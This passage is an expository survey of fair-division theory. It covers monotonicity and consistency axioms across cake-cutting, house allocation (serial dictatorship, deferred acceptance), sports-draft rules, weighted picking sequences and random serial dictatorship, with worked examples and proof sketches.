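This solution is the only efficient one that meets the equal-division lower bound and satisfies both replication invariance and a stronger linking axiom that Yves Sprumont and Lin Zhou imposed in 1999. The axiom requires that when the group and people's preferences change at the same time, everyone else be affected in the same direction. Replacing this axiom with separate ones for changes in the group and in preferences allows other solutions too.

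### Cutting a cake

In the *cake-cutting* problem, people divide something whose parts differ, such as land or broadcasting time, and disagree about which parts are valuable. A piece's value to a person is the sum of the values that person gives its parts. A division is *proportional* if each of n people considers their own piece worth at least 1/n of the whole.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, find that the classic procedures they check violate both population and resource monotonicity. One of them is cut and choose, in which one person cuts the cake into two pieces they value equally and the other picks one. In an example where the cake is a riverbank, the chooser gets a piece they value at about 7.5. When the riverbank gets longer, the cutter moves the cut into the stretch the chooser likes best, and the chooser's better piece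 is worth only about 6.1 to them.

Rules that maximise a sum do better. Suppose a rule applies the same increasing function to each person's value and picks the division with the highest total. If the function is *concave*, so that each additional unit of value adds no more than the one before, the rule is population monotonic. To see why, suppose someone leaves with nothing, and afterwards one of the others is worse off, having lost a slice to someone who is better off. Before the departure, the slice added at least as much to the total with the loser as it would have with the gainer. The loser now has less, so the slice would add at least as much with them as it did before. The gainer now has more, so it adds no more with them than it would have before. Returning the slice therefore doesn't reduce the total. Repeating this leads to a best division in which nobody who remains is worse off.

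A whole family of rules is therefore population monotonic, including the one that maximises the sum of values, which can leave someone with nothing. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai need other axioms to choose among them. The *Nash-optimal rule*, which maximises the product of values, is the only rule in the families they study that is proportional and resource monotonic and gives each person the same value in all tied divisions. It is also efficient, envy-free and population monotonic.

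The conflict Kim found for several goods therefore does not arise here. Because values add up, people never need one part of the cake to enjoy another. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai also show that the Nash-optimal rule coincides with a strong form of market equilibrium from equal incomes, so a market solution is population monotonic in this setting.

These results allow a piece to consist of many separate bits. But someone who wants to build a house may be able to use only the best connected part of their land. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) proves that when only connected pieces count, no efficient and proportional rule is either population monotonic or resource monotonic.

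The rule that gives everyone connected pieces of equal value, with that value as high as possible, is population monotonic. Its other properties depend on how value is measured. Measuring it as a share of what each person thinks the whole cake is worth makes the rule proportional but not resource monotonic, and measuring it as an absolute amount does the reverse. The paper leaves open whether any rule for an arbitrary number of people can be both proportional and resource monotonic without ever picking a division that could be improved for everyone.

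## One object each: serial dictatorship and priority rules

In a *house allocation problem*, such as assigning dormitory rooms to students, each person gets at most one object, nobody owns anything at the start, and no money changes hands. Everyone ranks the objects without ties. Sun (2017), in *Matching and Market Design*, traces the problem to a 1979 paper by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser. In the simplest version, there are as many objects as people and everyone gets exactly one. Other versions allow some people to get nothing and some objects to remain unassigned.

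Without money, no rule can always avoid envy. If two people report the same ranking, one of them must get an object that both prefer to what the other gets. Feng and Coreno (2026), in *Breaking Ties among Equals*, point out that every rule therefore contains some way of breaking ties between people with identical preferences. The simplest way is a fixed order, such as 1, 2, 3. Under *serial dictatorship*, people choose one at a time in that order, and each takes their favourite among the objects still available.

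| | Ranking | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | b, a, c | b |
| Person 2 | b, c, a | c |
| Person 3 | c, b, a | a |

Person 3 gets their least favourite object, but could only do better at the expense of someone who chose earlier, so the allocation is efficient. The rule is strategy-proof because a person's report matters only when it is their turn, and reporting truthfully then gets them the best object left. The rule is also consistent. If person 1 leaves with b, person 2 still prefers c to a. In general, each person takes the best object left by those before them, and it is still their best choice after some of the others leave with their objects.

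### How pairs reveal the order

Some theorems single out serial dictatorship without comparing groups of different sizes. Sun presents Lars-Gunnar Svensson's 1999 theorem that, for a fixed group, serial dictatorships are the only rules that are strategy-proof, neutral and *non-bossy*. A rule is non-bossy if nobody can change what others get without changing what they get themselves. Feng and Coreno replace neutrality and non-bossiness with the condition that, for any two people, the same one does better whenever they report identical rankings, whatever the ranking and whatever the others report. A strategy-proof rule that meets this condition and never leaves anyone preferring an unassigned object to what they get must be a serial dictatorship.

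Neither theorem prevents a rule from using unrelated orders for different groups. Suppose three people choose in the order 1, 2, 3, but person 2 chooses before person 1 when only those two are present. If all three prefer a to b and b to c, they get a, b and c respectively. If person 3 then leaves with c, person 2 chooses first and takes a instead of b, so the rule is not consistent.

The rule can be consistent only if its two-person orders contain no cycle. Suppose again that everyone ranks the objects in the order a, b, c. Whoever gets a must still get it when either of the others leaves, so this person must come before each of the others in two-person problems. If person 1 comes before 2, 2 before 3 and 3 before 1, nobody meets this condition, so these pairwise orders have no consistent extension, just like the cyclic priorities among claimants.

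Three people form three pairs, so there are eight ways to choose an order within every pair. Two of these choices are cycles, and the other six correspond to the six possible orders of all three people. With four people, there are 64 ways to order the people within every pair, and only 24 come from a single order of all four.

The pairs reveal everything else about the rule too. Ergin (2000), in *Consistency in house allocation problems*, proved a theorem that Sun states as follows: a rule must be a serial dictatorship if it is weakly Pareto optimal, pairwise consistent and pairwise neutral. *Weak Pareto optimality* is less demanding than efficiency, since it rules out an allocation only if another would make everyone strictly better off. The other two conditions are consistency and neutrality for pairs. One can prove the theorem in three steps:

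1. If two people have different favourites among two objects, each must get their favourite, because the only other allocation is worse for both. If they have the same favourite, one of them gets it, and by neutrality it is the same person whichever two objects they face. So each pair has an order.
2. The argument about a, b and c rules out cycles, so the pairwise orders come from a single order.
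3. In any group, consider the person who comes first in this order. If someone else had this person's favourite object, the two could be left alone with their two objects, and the first person would then get the favourite. By consistency, this person must already have it in the full group. The same reasoning applies to the second person and the objects that remain, and so on.

The proof uses weak Pareto optimality only for two people, but the resulting rule is fully efficient for groups of any size. The rule is also strategy-proof, although the proof does not assume this.

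### Efficiency from unanimity

Takamiya (2006), in *Consistency and unanimity in the house allocation problem I*, derives efficiency from an even weaker-looking axiom, for solutions as well as rules. *Unanimity* requires that if everyone can have their favourite object at the same time, the solution pick that allocation and no other. The axiom doesn't restrict the choice when two people have the same favourite, but Takamiya proves that any consistent solution that satisfies it picks only efficient allocations.

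For example, suppose persons 1, 2, 3 and 4 hold a, b, c and d, and all of them like d best. Of the other objects, person 1 likes b best, person 2 likes c best and person 3 likes a best, and each of these three ranks their own object next. These three could all gain by trading, but unanimity does not apply, because not everyone can have d. If person 4 leaves with d, the other three can each have their favourite of the remaining objects, so unanimity requires the solution to give them those objects. But if the solution picked the original allocation, consistency requires it to leave them with what they have. So no solution with both properties can pick that allocation.

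The general proof shows that every inefficient allocation contains such a group. Suppose each person points to whoever holds their favourite object. Following the pointers eventually leads round a ring, which may be one person pointing to themselves. We then remove the people in this ring and their favourites, and repeat the process with everyone else. If the allocation is inefficient, at least one ring contains several people. When everyone outside that ring leaves with their objects, each member can have their favourite among the objects that remain.

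The example also shows why bilateral consistency is not enough here. A solution could pick the unanimous allocation whenever there is one, and otherwise every allocation at which no two people want to swap. It satisfies unanimity and bilateral consistency but picks the inefficient allocation above, where no two of the four people want to swap.

Checking groups of three or four instead of pairs would not solve the problem for larger groups. Suppose a hundred people stand in a circle, and each likes the next person's object best and their own second best. All of them would gain if each took the next person's object, but no smaller group can gain by trading among themselves. So efficiency fails converse consistency here too, even if we check every group smaller than the full hundred.

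Takamiya proves that an allocation can be efficient for every smaller group but not for the whole group only if everyone could have their favourite object. Unanimity rules out this case by requiring the allocation that gives everyone their favourite whenever it exists. The solution that picks all efficient allocations is thus the only one that satisfies consistency, unanimity and a version of converse consistency that adds the same requirement. Takamiya also concludes that unanimity can replace efficiency in earlier theorems that assume both consistency and efficiency, including Ergin's.

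### Different priorities for different objects

A school district may rank pupils differently for each school, for instance by distance or whether they have a sibling there. A *priority structure* gives each object its own ranking of the people. An allocation violates somebody's priority if they prefer another object to their own and that object ranks them above the person who got it. Neutrality excludes rules that respect such rankings, unless the rankings are all the same.

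The standard way to respect priorities is *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1962. Everyone applies for their favourite object, and each object tentatively goes to the applicant with the highest priority. The others apply for their next choice, possibly displacing someone with lower priority, and this continues until no one has an application left to make. Everyone likes the result at least as much as any other allocation that respects the priorities. Deferred acceptance is therefore the only rule that can both respect the priorities and be efficient, but it is not always efficient.

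Sun gives an example with three people and two objects:

| | Acceptable objects, best first |
|---|---|
| Person 1 | b, a |
| Person 2 | a |
| Person 3 | a, b |

The priority order for object a is 1, 2, 3, and person 3 has priority over person 1 for object b. Persons 2 and 3 first apply for a, and person 1 applies for b. Person 2 has priority over person 3 for a, so person 3 applies for b and displaces person 1. Person 1 then applies for a and displaces person 2, who has no other acceptable object.

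The final allocation gives a to person 1, b to person 3 and nothing to person 2. Persons 1 and 3 would both like to swap, but person 2 also wants a and has higher priority for it than person 3. If person 2 leaves with nothing, deferred acceptance gives persons 1 and 3 their favourite objects. The rule is therefore neither efficient nor consistent under these priorities.

The cause is a *cycle*, in which person 1 comes before 2 and 2 before 3 for one object, but 3 comes before 1 for another. A priority structure with no cycles is *acyclic*. Ergin proved in 2002 that deferred acceptance is efficient exactly when the priorities are acyclic, as Ehlers and Klaus (2007) report in *Consistent house allocation*. Acyclicity is also necessary and sufficient for deferred acceptance to be consistent, and for it to prevent groups from gaining by misreporting together.

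Two people can never form a cycle, so deferred acceptance is efficient for them whatever their priorities, even if person 1 comes first for a and person 2 comes first for b. With three people, some combinations of these pairwise priorities create a cycle.

When priorities are acyclic, two people can be in a different order for two objects only if nobody stands between them on either list. It follows that no three people can each come first for some object. If persons 1, 2 and 3 did, then person 2 or 3 (say 2) would stand between the other two on the list that person 1 heads. Person 3 would be ahead of person 1 on the list that person 3 heads, which completes a cycle. By the same argument, if two people share the first places, they take the top two positions on every list.

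One can then remove the people at the top and repeat the argument for everyone else. Acyclic priorities therefore amount to a single queue in which people stand alone or in pairs, and only the order within a pair can differ between objects. For example, if persons 1 and 2 are the first pair, person 1 may be first for a and person 2 first for b. Both may get their favourites, or one may have to settle for a second choice, but neither ever has to give way to person 3. Serial dictatorship is the case in which the queue is the same for every object.

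### The last people in the queue

Ehlers and Klaus (2007) start from axioms instead of given priorities. They assume that there are at least four potential participants, that people may get nothing and that objects may remain unassigned. They show that any consistent, strategy-proof and efficient rule respects an acyclic priority structure, except that up to three people at the bottom of each object's priority list may have no fixed order among themselves. They don't assume neutrality.

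An example shows why the exception is necessary. Persons 1 and 2 choose last, after everyone else has chosen in a fixed order. If at most one object is left for these two, person 2 chooses first, and if more are left, person 1 does. When somebody earlier in the order leaves with their object, the number left for persons 1 and 2 stays the same, so the rule is consistent. It is also efficient, and it is strategy-proof because persons 1 and 2 cannot influence which of them chooses first.

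This rule is also neutral because it depends on the number of objects, not on which ones they are. It does not contradict Ergin's theorem because Sun states that theorem for problems with as many objects as people. In those problems, the last two people always have two objects to choose from, so the extra freedom never applies.

Feng and Coreno call a rule a *sequential dictatorship* if people choose one at a time and who chooses next may depend on what earlier people took. Such rules are efficient and strategy-proof. For a fixed group, this dependence can begin with the second person. By Ehlers and Klaus's theorem, consistency limits it to the last three people.

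The proof shows why people higher up have less freedom. Suppose that four people want only object x, and person 1 gets it when it is the only object. Could person 1 lose x to someone else because another object, y, is also available? The proof assumes so and derives a contradiction:

1. Let persons 2, 3 and 4 also accept y as a second choice. One of them gets y. If that person leaves with it, only x remains, so person 1 must get x. We can label the others so that person 2 gets y. If person 2 no longer accepts y, it goes to one of the other two, say person 3. So when only y is available, person 2 comes before 3 and 4, and person 3 comes before 4.
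2. Now let person 1 accept y as a second choice while the others want only x. By assumption, person 1 could not get x by reporting that only x was acceptable, so by strategy-proofness person 1 cannot get it now. Person 1 therefore gets y. Persons 2 and 3 cannot get x, because step 1 implies that each would lose it to person 1 if the two were alone with both objects. So person 4 gets x. Once person 1 leaves with y, this means that person 4 comes before 2 and 3 when only x is available.
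3. Finally, let persons 2, 3 and 4 share x and y without person 1. Persons 2 and 3 prefer x, person 4 prefers y, and all three accept either object. Someone must get nothing.

No outcome of the last problem works. If person 4 gets nothing, the person with y can leave, and person 4 should then get x. If person 4 gets x, person 4 and the person with y would both gain by swapping. If person 4 gets y, the person with x can leave, and whichever of persons 2 and 3 has nothing should then get y.

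The argument needs three people who come after person 1, so it does not apply to the last three. Ehlers and Klaus use all of this freedom in a rule for three people and two objects. When only one object is available, person 1 has top priority for it. When both are available, the priority order is 2, 1, 3 for a and 3, 1, 2 for b. These two orders contain a cycle, but the rule is still efficient, strategy-proof and consistent. One can also let any number of other people choose first and then apply the rule to the last three.

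If new people can always join at the back of every list, everyone has at least three people behind them, so the exception disappears. If the list of potential participants is fixed, the last few people always have some freedom that those ahead of them lack.

Ehlers and Klaus removed this freedom in an earlier paper by replacing consistency with *reallocation-consistency*, which requires any group that divides only the objects its members received to divide them in the same way as before. Under ordinary consistency, those who stay can also receive the unassigned objects. In the first example, suppose persons 1 and 2 both want only x, and y is also available. Person 1 gets x and y remains unassigned. If the two then divide only x, person 2 gets it, which violates reallocation-consistency. The rules that satisfy reallocation-consistency, efficiency and strategy-proofness are exactly the efficient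 priority rules.

All these results assume that nobody is indifferent between two objects. Ehlers and Klaus conclude that if people can be indifferent, efficiency, strategy-proofness and ordinary consistency leave only rules that are almost serial dictatorships.

### When people leave without their objects

In Sun's example of a cycle, person 2 has no object, so consistency and population monotonicity both apply when person 2 leaves. Persons 1 and 3 both gain, which violates consistency but not population monotonicity.

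Deferred acceptance is population monotonic under any priorities. The order in which people apply does not affect the final result, so we can assume a newcomer applies after everyone else has finished. The newcomer may displace someone, who may then displace someone else, but nobody already present gains. Ehlers and Klaus (2014) prove that, given a few basic requirements weaker than efficiency, the deferred acceptance rules are the only ones that are both strategy-proof and population monotonic.

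Adding efficiency rules out cyclic priorities. Ehlers, Klaus and Pápai (2002), in *Strategy-Proofness and Population-Monotonicity for House Allocation Problems*, describe all the rules that are population monotonic, strategy-proof and efficient. These rules assign objects step by step. At each step, at most two people trade objects from endowments set by a hierarchy. The pairs in an acyclic queue work in much the same way. Each member of the first pair in effect starts with the objects for which they have priority, and can take one of those or swap with the other member.

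We can also infer an order from pairs under population monotonicity. The argument about a, b and c still works if all three objects remain available when someone leaves. A cyclic set of pairwise orders therefore has no population monotonic extension either.

For money claims, population monotonicity only put ceilings on the awards in larger groups, but here it can determine the whole order. Suppose every group uses some serial dictatorship, the set of objects is fixed, and there are enough for everyone. If person 1 comes before person 2 in a large group, suppose both like object *a* best and everyone else has a different favourite. Person 1 then gets *a*. If the others leave without taking any objects, population monotonicity requires that person 1 still get *a*, so person 1 must also come before person 2 in the pair.

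But consistency does not imply population monotonicity, even for efficient and strategy-proof rules. The rule where the order of the last two people depends on how many objects are left is a counterexample. Suppose there are two objects, x and y. Person 3 chooses first and takes y. Only x remains, so person 2 gets it. If person 3 instead leaves with nothing, both objects remain and person 1 chooses first. If person 1 takes x, person 2 loses it because person 3 left.

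All the rules in the following table are strategy-proof.

| Rule | Efficient | Consistent | Population monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship with one order for all groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deferred acceptance with acyclic priorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deferred acceptance with cyclic priorities | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed order, except that the last two change places depending on the number of objects left | Yes | Yes | No |
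| Serial dictatorship with conflicting orders for different groups | Yes | No | No |

The rule in the fourth row also violates resource monotonicity, because person 2 gets x when it is the only object but can lose it when y is added. Requiring resource monotonicity leads back to two-person trades. Ehlers and Klaus (2004), in *Resource-Monotonicity for House Allocation Problems*, combine it with efficiency and the requirement that preferences over unavailable objects not matter. If everyone prefers any object to none, the rules that meet all three requirements proceed in steps, and at each step either one person chooses freely or two people trade from their endowments.

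## Several objects each: drafts and problems with fewer objects

In a sports draft, teams take turns choosing new players, usually with the weakest team first, until no players are left. Suppose two teams draft five players. Team 1 picks first and ranks the players a, c, b, e, d, while Team 2 ranks them c, a, d, b, e. Team 1 takes a, Team 2 takes c, Team 1 takes b, Team 2 takes d, and Team 1 gets e.

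A *draft rule* works this way for any number of people and objects, repeating the same order in every round. If there are no more objects than people, the draft has only one round and is a serial dictatorship.

The teams in this example rank single players but receive several, so we need to compare bundles to judge whether a team is better off. Under *pairwise dominance*, one bundle is at least as good as another if each object in the second can be paired with a different object in the first that the person likes at least as much. For Team 1, a and b are better than c and e, because a is better than c and b is better than e. But pairwise dominance doesn't rank a and d against c and b, because the first bundle has the best and worst of the four players and the second has the two in the middle.

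Coreno and Balbuzanov (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Draft Rules*, point out that one bundle dominates another exactly when its total value is at least as high for all positive object values that fit the ranking. This assumes that a bundle's value is the sum of its objects' values, which rules out a team wanting a certain receiver only if it also gets a certain quarterback.

### Losing a player

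*Resource monotonicity* requires that when more objects become available to the same people, everyone gets a bundle at least as good as before. Equivalently, nobody gains when an object is removed. "At least as good" here means pairwise dominance, so a bundle that is better only for some values of the objects doesn't qualify.

Suppose player a gets injured and withdraws before the draft.

| Turn | Available with a | Pick | Available without a | Pick |
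|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | a, b, c, d, e | a | b, c, d, e | c |
| Team 2 | b, c, d, e | c | b, d, e | d |
| Team 1 | b, d, e | b | b, e | b |
| Team 2 | d, e | d | e | e |
| Team 1 | e | e | none | none |

Team 1 now gets c and b instead of a, b and e. Team 2 gets d and e instead of c and d, so it is also worse off, although it never had a.

At every turn, the shorter draft lacks exactly one player who is available in the longer one. If the team picks that player in the longer draft, it has to pick another in the shorter one, who then becomes the missing player. Otherwise it picks the same player in both drafts. So no pick in the shorter draft is better than the pick at the same turn in the longer one. The same reasoning works for any order of turns, as long as an extra object only adds a turn at the end.

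### One rule for a fixed group

Because pairwise dominance leaves some comparisons open, Coreno and Balbuzanov say that a person envies another unless their own bundle is at least as good as the other's under pairwise dominance. They prove that, for a fixed group, draft rules are the only rules with four properties:

- *Respect for priority*: there is an order of the people in which nobody envies anyone who comes later.
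- *Envy-freeness up to one object*: if one person envies another, removing a single object from the other's bundle ends the envy.
- *Non-wastefulness*: the rule assigns every available object.
- Resource monotonicity.

In the example with all five players, Team 2 envies Team 1, which has three players. The envy disappears if we ignore Team 1's first pick, a. Team 2 chose c before Team 1 chose b, and d before Team 1 got e, so Team 2 finds its own bundle at least as good as the rest of Team 1's. Serial dictatorship does not have this property when people can take several objects, since Team 1 could take all five players on its first turn.

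To see why only the draft satisfies all four axioms, we can start with no players and add them in the order in which the teams pick them:

1. If only a is available, somebody must get a, and by respect for priority it is Team 1.
2. When c is added, resource monotonicity requires that Team 1 keep a, its favourite. If it also got c, it would have two players and Team 2 none, which violates envy-freeness up to one object. So Team 2 gets c.
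3. When b is added, both teams keep their favourites. If Team 2 got b, it would have more players than Team 1, which comes first. So Team 1 gets b.
4. When d is added, Team 1 must keep a and get another player at least as good as b. Team 2 keeps c, so this player must be b. Team 2 gets d, since otherwise Team 1 would have three players and Team 2 only one.
5. When e is added, both teams again keep what they have, and Team 1 gets e by respect for priority.

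The proof uses the two envy axioms only to compare bundle sizes. No one can have fewer objects than someone later in the order, and no two people's bundles can differ by more than one object in size.

None of the four axioms is redundant. Without non-wastefulness, a rule could give nobody anything, and without envy-freeness up to one object, it could give everything to the first person. A *snake draft*, which reverses the order in every second round, violates only respect for priority.

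A draft with a single exception can violate only resource monotonicity. Suppose person 1 ranks three objects x, y, z and person 2 ranks them y, z, x. For this problem, the rule gives x and y to person 1 and z to person 2. Person 2 envies person 1, but would not if we removed y from person 1's share, because person 2 prefers z to x. In every other problem the rule is an ordinary draft, so person 2 gets y when only x and y are available. Adding z therefore makes person 2 worse off.

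In the Australian Football League, teams must sign the players they pick, so they often pass in later rounds. When people can reject objects in this way, the theorem needs two more axioms. Nobody may get an object they find unacceptable, and a person's bundle must stay the same if they shorten their list of acceptable objects without removing anything in that bundle.

### Finding the order from pairs

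The theorem for a fixed group assumes that some order exists, without specifying which. With a variable population, Coreno and Balbuzanov derive the order from other axioms. They show that draft rules are the only rules that satisfy efficiency, envy-freeness up to one object, resource monotonicity, consistency, neutrality and *top-object consistency*.

Top-object consistency removes objects instead of people. Everyone sets aside the best object in their bundle, and the rule divides the remaining objects among the same people. Each person must get the rest of their old bundle. In the example, the teams set aside a and c. When they draft the remaining three players, Team 1 takes b, Team 2 takes d and Team 1 gets e, as before.

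Efficiency here means that no other allocation gives everyone a bundle at least as good under pairwise dominance. This is weaker than efficiency for people's full preferences over bundles. For example, if two teams both rank four players w, x, y, z, the draft gives w and y to the first and x and z to the second. Both teams might gain if the first traded w for x and z, but we can't tell from their rankings alone.

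The first part of the proof derives the order from problems with two people and two objects. Efficiency and envy-freeness up to one object imply that each person gets one object. As in the proof of Ergin's theorem, neutrality then implies that the same person always gets the favourite object when both have the same favourite. We call this person the winner of the pair.

Resource monotonicity extends this to problems with one object. Suppose the loser got an object x when it was the only one available. If we add an object y that both people like less, the loser must still get x, since y would be worse. But the winner gets x when both objects are available, so the winner must also get x when it is the only one.

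This step excludes the previous section's rule, in which the last two people swap places depending on how many objects are left. So if we assume resource monotonicity, the reasoning behind Ergin's theorem also applies to problems with fewer objects than people, and we don't need to assume strategy-proofness.

As in the previous section, consistency ensures that the pairwise results come from a single order. If there are no more objects than people, nobody can get two objects, because someone else would then have none. The rule must therefore be a serial dictatorship with this order.

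The second part deals with larger numbers of objects by induction. Suppose the rule agrees with the draft for our two teams when there are at most four players. We add a fifth player, e, who is the last pick in the draft with five. As in the fixed-group proof, resource monotonicity implies that both teams keep the players they had, so we only need to determine who gets e.

Each team now sets aside its best player, leaving b, d and e. We know that the rule divides these three by giving b and e to Team 1 and d to Team 2. By top-object consistency, e must also go to Team 1 when all five are available.

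The rule for two people and two objects therefore determines the rule for any number of people and objects. The proof requires consistency and neutrality only for pairs, and the only remaining choice is the order of the potential participants.

Coreno and Balbuzanov give a counterexample for each axiom. One rule uses some picking order for pairs and the reverse order for all other groups, and violates only consistency. The snake draft violates only top-object consistency. Suppose two teams both rank four players in the order w, x, y, z. Team 1 picks first and last and gets w and z, while Team 2 gets x and y. If the teams set aside their first picks, w and x, and start a new snake draft, Team 1 again picks first and takes y instead of z. The snake draft and the ordinary draft agree whenever there are no more objects than people, so without top-object consistency, problems of that size would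 not determine the later rounds.

### A two-person conflict over honest picks

Draft rules are not strategy-proof. Suppose Team 1 picks first and ranks three players a, b, c, while Team 2 ranks them b, c, a. If both pick honestly, Team 1 gets a and c. But if Team 1 takes b first, Team 2 takes c, and Team 1 ends up with a and b.

Every other efficient rule that is envy-free up to one object also has this problem. Coreno and Balbuzanov first prove this for two people and four objects. The table shows three pairs of reports and, for each pair, every allocation that meets both requirements.

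| Person 1 reports | Person 2 reports | Possible allocations (person 1; person 2) |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c | a and c; b and d |
| b, d, a, c | d, b, c, a | a and b; c and d |
| a, b, c, d | d, b, c, a | a and b; c and d, or a and c; b and d |

Suppose the reports in the third row are honest. If the rule picks the first allocation, person 2 can get b instead of c by submitting their report from the first row. If it picks the second, person 1 can get b instead of c by submitting their report from the second row.

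The conflict extends to any larger group, and proving this does not require consistency or any other axiom that links groups of different sizes. The proof adds two objects for each additional person and assumes that the newcomers rank the original four objects last. By efficiency, the original two people then face the same conflict.

The lies that help in a draft are at least not obvious manipulations, in the sense used earlier for the uniform rule. The worst case for a team is that all the others share its ranking, and then picking honestly is the best it can do.

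### Unequal entitlements

When parties form a coalition government, they may pick ministries in turn, but a large party should get more picks than a small one. *Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division* (Chakraborty, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2021) studies the order of picks, called a *picking sequence*. Many picking sequences come from methods for apportioning parliamentary seats. Under a divisor method, the next pick goes to the party with the smallest f(t)/w, where w is the party's entitlement, t is the number of ministries it has already picked, and f depends on the method. For Jefferson's method, f(t) = t + 1.

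All divisor methods are resource monotonic by the argument above, because an extra ministry adds a pick at the end and leaves the earlier turns unchanged. They are also population monotonic. A party's value of f(t)/w doesn't depend on the other parties, so a newcomer takes some turns without changing the order in which the others pick. The others then have fewer ministries to choose from at each turn, and some may lose their last turns.

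The Quota method is resource monotonic but not population monotonic. Suppose three parties have 5, 2 and 2 seats and there are four ministries. With ties going to the second party, the parties pick in the order 1, 1, 2, 3. If a fourth party with one seat joins, the first party's quota for two ministries falls from 10/9 to exactly 1, so it can't take the second pick. The order becomes 1, 2, 1, 3. The new party gets no ministry, but the second party picks earlier and may get a better one.

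Maximising the product of the parties' values violates both kinds of monotonicity, even if all parties have equal entitlements. The same rule satisfies both in cake-cutting, so that result depends on being able to divide the cake anywhere.

Chakraborty and colleagues also find that one can check a weighted version of envy-freeness up to one object by comparing two parties at a time. For every pair of parties i and j, from j's second pick onward, the number of picks i has made divided by one less than the number j has made must be at least the ratio of i's entitlement to j's. Adams's method is the only divisor method that always satisfies this condition.

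But Chakraborty and colleagues show that with three parties, a party can lose by having more seats under all five traditional divisor methods, including Jefferson's and Webster's. This cannot happen with two parties under any divisor method, so two-party cases are not enough to tell whether a method allows it.

For example, suppose three parties use Jefferson's method to divide ministries a, b, c, d and e. Party 1 values them at 12, 10, 9, 8 and 1. Apart from a, party 2 likes b best and d second best, and party 3 likes c best and e second best. Party 2 has 5 seats and party 3 has 4.

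| Party 1's seats | Order of picks | Party 1 gets | Party 2 gets | Party 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1, 2, 1, 3, 1 | a, c, d | b | e |
| 11 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 1 | a, b, e | d | c |

With two more seats, party 1 can take b before party 2 does. Party 2 then takes d, and party 3 takes c, which party 1 would otherwise have had. Party 1's total value falls from 29 to 23. With only two parties, no third party could take c in the meantime.

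## Lotteries over objects

Heo (2011) explains in *Probabilistic assignment of objects* that many institutions use lotteries because a deterministic rule for assigning rooms must favour one of two students with the same ranking, while a lottery can at least give them equal chances.

The best-known method, *random serial dictatorship*, puts the people in a random order, with every order equally likely, and lets them choose in that order, as under an ordinary serial dictatorship. Suppose persons 1 and 2 both rank three objects in the order a, b, c, and person 3 ranks them b, c, a.

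| Order drawn | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | b | c |
| 1, 3, 2 | a | c | b |
| 2, 1, 3 | b | a | c |
| 2, 3, 1 | c | a | b |
| 3, 1, 2 | a | c | b |
| 3, 2, 1 | c | a | b |

Counting the orders gives each person's chances:

| | Object a | Object b | Object c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Person 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

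People report only rankings, so we must compare lotteries without knowing how much more someone likes one object than another. One lottery is *at least as good* as another for a person if, for every number k, it gives them at least as high a chance of getting one of their k favourite objects. As with bundles in a draft, some pairs of lotteries cannot be compared.

Random serial dictatorship treats equals equally, since people with the same ranking have the same chances. It is *ex-post efficient*, meaning every assignment it can produce is efficient. It is also strategy-proof, meaning people who report their true ranking always get a lottery at least as good as any they could get by lying.

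### Two ways to leave with a lottery

To test consistency, we have to say what a person takes with them when they hold only chances. Suppose person 1 leaves.

One possibility is to draw person 1's object first and remove it. The other two people then face an ordinary problem with the two remaining objects, but which objects remain depends on the draw.

| Person 1 leaves with | Chance | Person 2 then gets | Person 3 then gets |
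|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | b or c, with equal chances | b or c, with equal chances |
| b | 1/6 | a | c |
| c | 1/3 | a | b |

*Draw-first consistency* requires that the others' chances, averaged over these draws, stay the same. Here person 2's chances average 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 instead of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, so random serial dictatorship fails this requirement.

Random serial dictatorship is not consistent because it draws a new order for those who stay. Person 1 gets object a only by choosing before person 2. In two of the three orders that give person 1 object a, person 3 also chooses before person 2 and gets b. The new draw instead gives persons 2 and 3 equal chances of b. If they kept their places in the old order, they would receive the same objects as before, because every serial dictatorship with a fixed order is consistent.

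The other possibility is to treat chances as fractions of objects. Person 1 leaves with 1/2 of a, 1/6 of b and 1/3 of c. The remaining *capacities* are 1/2 of a, 5/6 of b and 2/3 of c. Persons 2 and 3 must each get fractions that add up to 1. *Fractional consistency* requires the rule to give them the same fractions as before, so person 2 must get 1/2 of a, 1/6 of b and 1/3 of c.

A rule for whole objects doesn't cover dividing 5/6 of an object, so we first have to extend it to fractional capacities. For random serial dictatorship, we could let people take turns in a random order, each taking fractions of their favorite remaining objects until the fractions add up to 1. If person 2 goes first, they take 1/2 of a and 1/2 of b. If person 3 goes first, they take all 5/6 of b and some of c, which leaves person 2 with 1/2 of a and 1/2 of c. On average, person 2 gets 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so this extension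 is not consistent either, though others may be.

### Drawing the object first

The draw-first version comes from *Consistency in the probabilistic assignment model* (Chambers, 2004). *Rawlsian Assignments* (Demeulemeester and Pereyra, 2026) reports that a rule that satisfies this version and treats equals equally must give everyone the same chance of every object. This *equal-chance rule* ignores preferences, so if two people share two objects and have different favourites, each still gets their less preferred object half the time.

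An example shows why such a rule can't simply give two people their favourites when these differ. Suppose it does, and that it gives two people with the same favourite an equal chance of getting it. Let three people rank the objects a, b and c from best to worst. Person 1 ranks them a, b, c, person 2 ranks them a, c, b, and person 3 ranks them b, a, c.

1. If person 1 leaves and b is still there, person 3 prefers b to the other object and person 2 prefers the other object to b. So person 2 never gets b.
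2. Person 2 therefore leaves with a or c. If person 2 takes c, person 3 gets b, and if person 2 takes a, persons 1 and 3 have equal chances of b and c. So person 3 never gets a.
3. Person 3 therefore always leaves a behind. Persons 1 and 2 both like it best, so each has a 1/2 chance of it. By step 2, person 3 then gets c with a chance of 1/4.
4. But when person 3 leaves with c, persons 1 and 2 have equal chances of a and b. Person 2 therefore sometimes gets b, which contradicts step 1.

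Draw-first consistency is a much stronger requirement for lotteries than consistency is for money or hours of work, because the rule must reproduce the original chances after a draw has settled part of the outcome.

### Rules that pass the fractional test

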